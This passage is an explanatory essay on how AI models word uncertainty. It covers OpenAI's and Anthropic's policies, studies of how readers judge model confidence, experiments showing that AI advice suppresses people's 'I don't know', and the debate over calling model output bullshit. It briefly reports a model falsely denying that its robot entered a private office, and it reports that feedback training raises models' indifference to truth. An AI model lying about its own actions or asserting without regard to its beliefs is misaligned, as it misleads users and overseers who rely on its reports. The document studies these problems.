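OpenAI counted giving up too easily as a fault. On a hard competition maths problem, a model that described its failed attempts and offered to continue had only "minor issues", but one that replied that the question was too hard broke the rules. Another example used MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters computed from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model may give it from memory, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a small flaw. For the hash of "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. To treat both hashes correctly, a model has to distinguish a string it has memorised from one it is making up.

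By default, models were to express doubt in ordinary words such as "I think" or "I don't know", and to give percentages only when asked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance written for models that did not reason before answering. The company also changed GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to cut unnecessary caveats.

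Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, released in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In it, Anthropic asks Claude to meet a higher standard of honesty than many people expect of each other, and to be calibrated, which includes not sounding more or less sure than it is. Anthropic considers overcaution, including needless caveats, as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. The constitution has no ranking like OpenAI's and leaves more to Claude's judgement.

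Both documents set targets for how models should behave. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a goal.

### What readers infer from an explanation

A model may assign its answer a probability of 46% and then explain it so fluently that a reader is 95% sure it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) measured this gap. In the study, 301 people in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probability.

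In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were wrong, but participants received little of that information. They also overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, and participants had no way of knowing that the questions were unusually hard for it. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so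 poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and some gave only the opening phrase and the answer (about 9 words). Readers were less confident when the model expressed more doubt. They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for those with only the phrase and the answer, a difference too small to matter.

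In this experiment the phrases were unrelated to the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated a model that hedged accurately, by keeping only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's probability. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. This is encouraging, but nobody in the study used a model that hedged this way throughout, and people might respond differently once they had learned that its hedges were reliable.

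Judging the model's answers more accurately did not lead participants to give better answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but mostly didn't know a better one, and the study gave them no way to look one up.

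The three models are long out of date. The finding about length is less likely to be, since it concerns readers.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The participants in that study had to judge an answer they had already been given. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice changes people's decision to answer at all. Its five experiments, with 3,132 people, used the same six questions about visual details in films, such as what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and participants could always decline to answer.

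The researchers chose questions that the advising model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be sensible reliance on a good tool. After the first experiment, they showed people recorded answers from the model instead of live ones. In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

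| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, recorded advice on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, also asked for confidence | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no confidence question | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
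| 4, advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, with money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, access to AI lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100. (That experiment also had the lowest rate of declining without AI, perhaps because asking people how confident they are encourages them to guess.)

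The low accuracy suggests that most people copied the advice. Of the 18 recorded answers offered as advice, one was acceptable and another was partly acceptable because it said a football team's white shirts had blue trim instead of red. Someone who copied the advice every time would have scored about 6% or 11%, depending on whether the researchers counted the second answer as correct. People with access to the advice gave fewer right answers in total, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

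Without money at stake, wrong answers carried no penalty and people had little reason to decline, so the groups with money at stake are more informative. Under their payment rule, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. But in the third experiment, people with AI advice answered 92% of the questions and got only 17% of those right. Under the payment rule, they would have lost an average of 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI. Money made people ask for advice a little less often and overrule it more. The researchers had also predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no sign of this.

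Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice that was usually right, so these figures do not show how AI affects people's accuracy in general. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were often right on the same questions, though all three got Monica's vehicle wrong. A person who stops saying "I don't know" because a usually reliable model has supplied the answer may be better off. The experiments also can't show whether a hedge would have made people more willing to decline to answer, because none of the recorded answers expressed any doubt about its main claim.

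In an experiment, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people advice that was sometimes wrong. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the 359 participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

### Four ways to word a doubtful answer

Suppose a user wants a model's best guess about which car Monica has, and the model gives a Fiat 500 a 40% probability, more than any other car. It could word its answer in any of these ways.

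| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Monica drives a Fiat 500. |
| General disclaimer | Monica drives a Fiat 500. AI can make mistakes, so check important information. |
| Numerical confidence | Monica drives a Fiat 500 (40% confident). |
| Basis and check | Possibly a Fiat 500, but I'm going from memory and can't name a source. A still from the film would settle it. |

The bare assertion is the worst of the four, at least when the answer is doubtful. It resembles the advice that people copied in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, and the ordinary explanations that left Steyvers and colleagues' readers only slightly better than chance.

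A general disclaimer appears under every answer, so it cannot help readers pick out the wrong ones. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are wrong and a reader has time to check 30. With only the disclaimer, the reader must choose at random and will find about 9 errors. If the model instead writes "I'm not sure" on 30 answers, and 18 of them are wrong, the reader can check those 30 and find 18 errors. A disclaimer might still make people more careful overall, but neither group of researchers tested one.

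A number conveys more than a phrase like "somewhat sure", which two readers may interpret quite differently, and it lets readers set their own threshold for relying on an answer. But it is only as good as the model's calibration, and in Mason and Anand's four small models, stated confidence was worse than useless. Steyvers and colleagues did not show readers numbers, so their results don't favor either percentages or OpenAI's default of words.

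Participants who could tell an answer was doubtful had nothing better to replace it with, and only the fourth wording points them to a way of finding out. It can also expose a weak step in the model's reasoning. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about Monica's car, it cited a database of cars in films, which listed a Toyota Auris as the vehicle of "a main character", and concluded that this was Monica's. She actually drives a Toyota Aygo. A reader who saw that reasoning could notice that the database didn't name the character.

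Most readers might not notice, though. The longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' study also gave reasons, and they raised readers' confidence without improving their judgement. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), an early study of 118 students, found that a written justification made no significant difference to how much weight the students gave the advice. A model can also invent a source, or give reasons that had no part in producing the answer.

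The evidence therefore favours wording that varies with the model's confidence over wording that is always the same. There is a good case for also stating the basis for an answer and a way to check it, but that case rests on argument. It is strongest when the addition is short and the check is easy. An experiment could settle much of this by showing different readers the same answers, some right and some wrong, in each of the four wordings and letting them look things up. It should measure how often readers end up with the right answer, as well as how well they judge whether the model is right.

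### Bullshit, lies and mistakes

Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than wording. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true. They argue that a language model is built to produce convincing text and has no concern for truth, so its output is bullshit even when it is correct. They prefer this word to "hallucination", which suggests that the model normally perceives the world and sometimes perceives it wrongly.

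They call bullshit "soft" if the speaker is indifferent to truth, and "hard" if the speaker also tries to mislead people about their aims. They are confident only that the soft kind applies. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly criticizes later training for rewarding models more for seeming sincere and helpful than for having evidence. Despite its title, the paper describes indifference to truth rather than deliberate deception.

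Hicks and colleagues' argument that language models are bullshitters, indifferent to the truth, is strongest for a model fresh from pretraining, which learns to predict true and false text in the same way. It is weaker for a finished assistant. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, which a model indifferent to being wrong would not do. Another objection is that only a being that could care about truth can fail to care about it, so a model is no more a bullshitter than a broken thermometer is. Hicks and colleagues could reply that soft bullshit requires no intentions, but then calling a model a bullshitter adds little to calling it unreliable except an accusation.

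*Machine Bullshit*, a 2025 study by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, turned the dispute into something measurable. Its index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between a model's internal confidence that a statement is true and whether it asserts the statement. Honest models and consistent liars both score 0, since what they assert depends on what they believe, while a model whose assertions have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. Training on human feedback raised the score. The index measures indifference to the model's own beliefs, which may themselves be false.

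Different kinds of false statements by a model need different names. DeepSeek-V3 gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai although it had been told to answer only if it knew, and "bullshit" is a fair description of those answers. When Claude Fable 5.1 denied that its robot had entered a private office, in runs where it knew otherwise, the denial was closer to a lie. A model that still names Rishi Sunak as prime minister is simply making a mistake.
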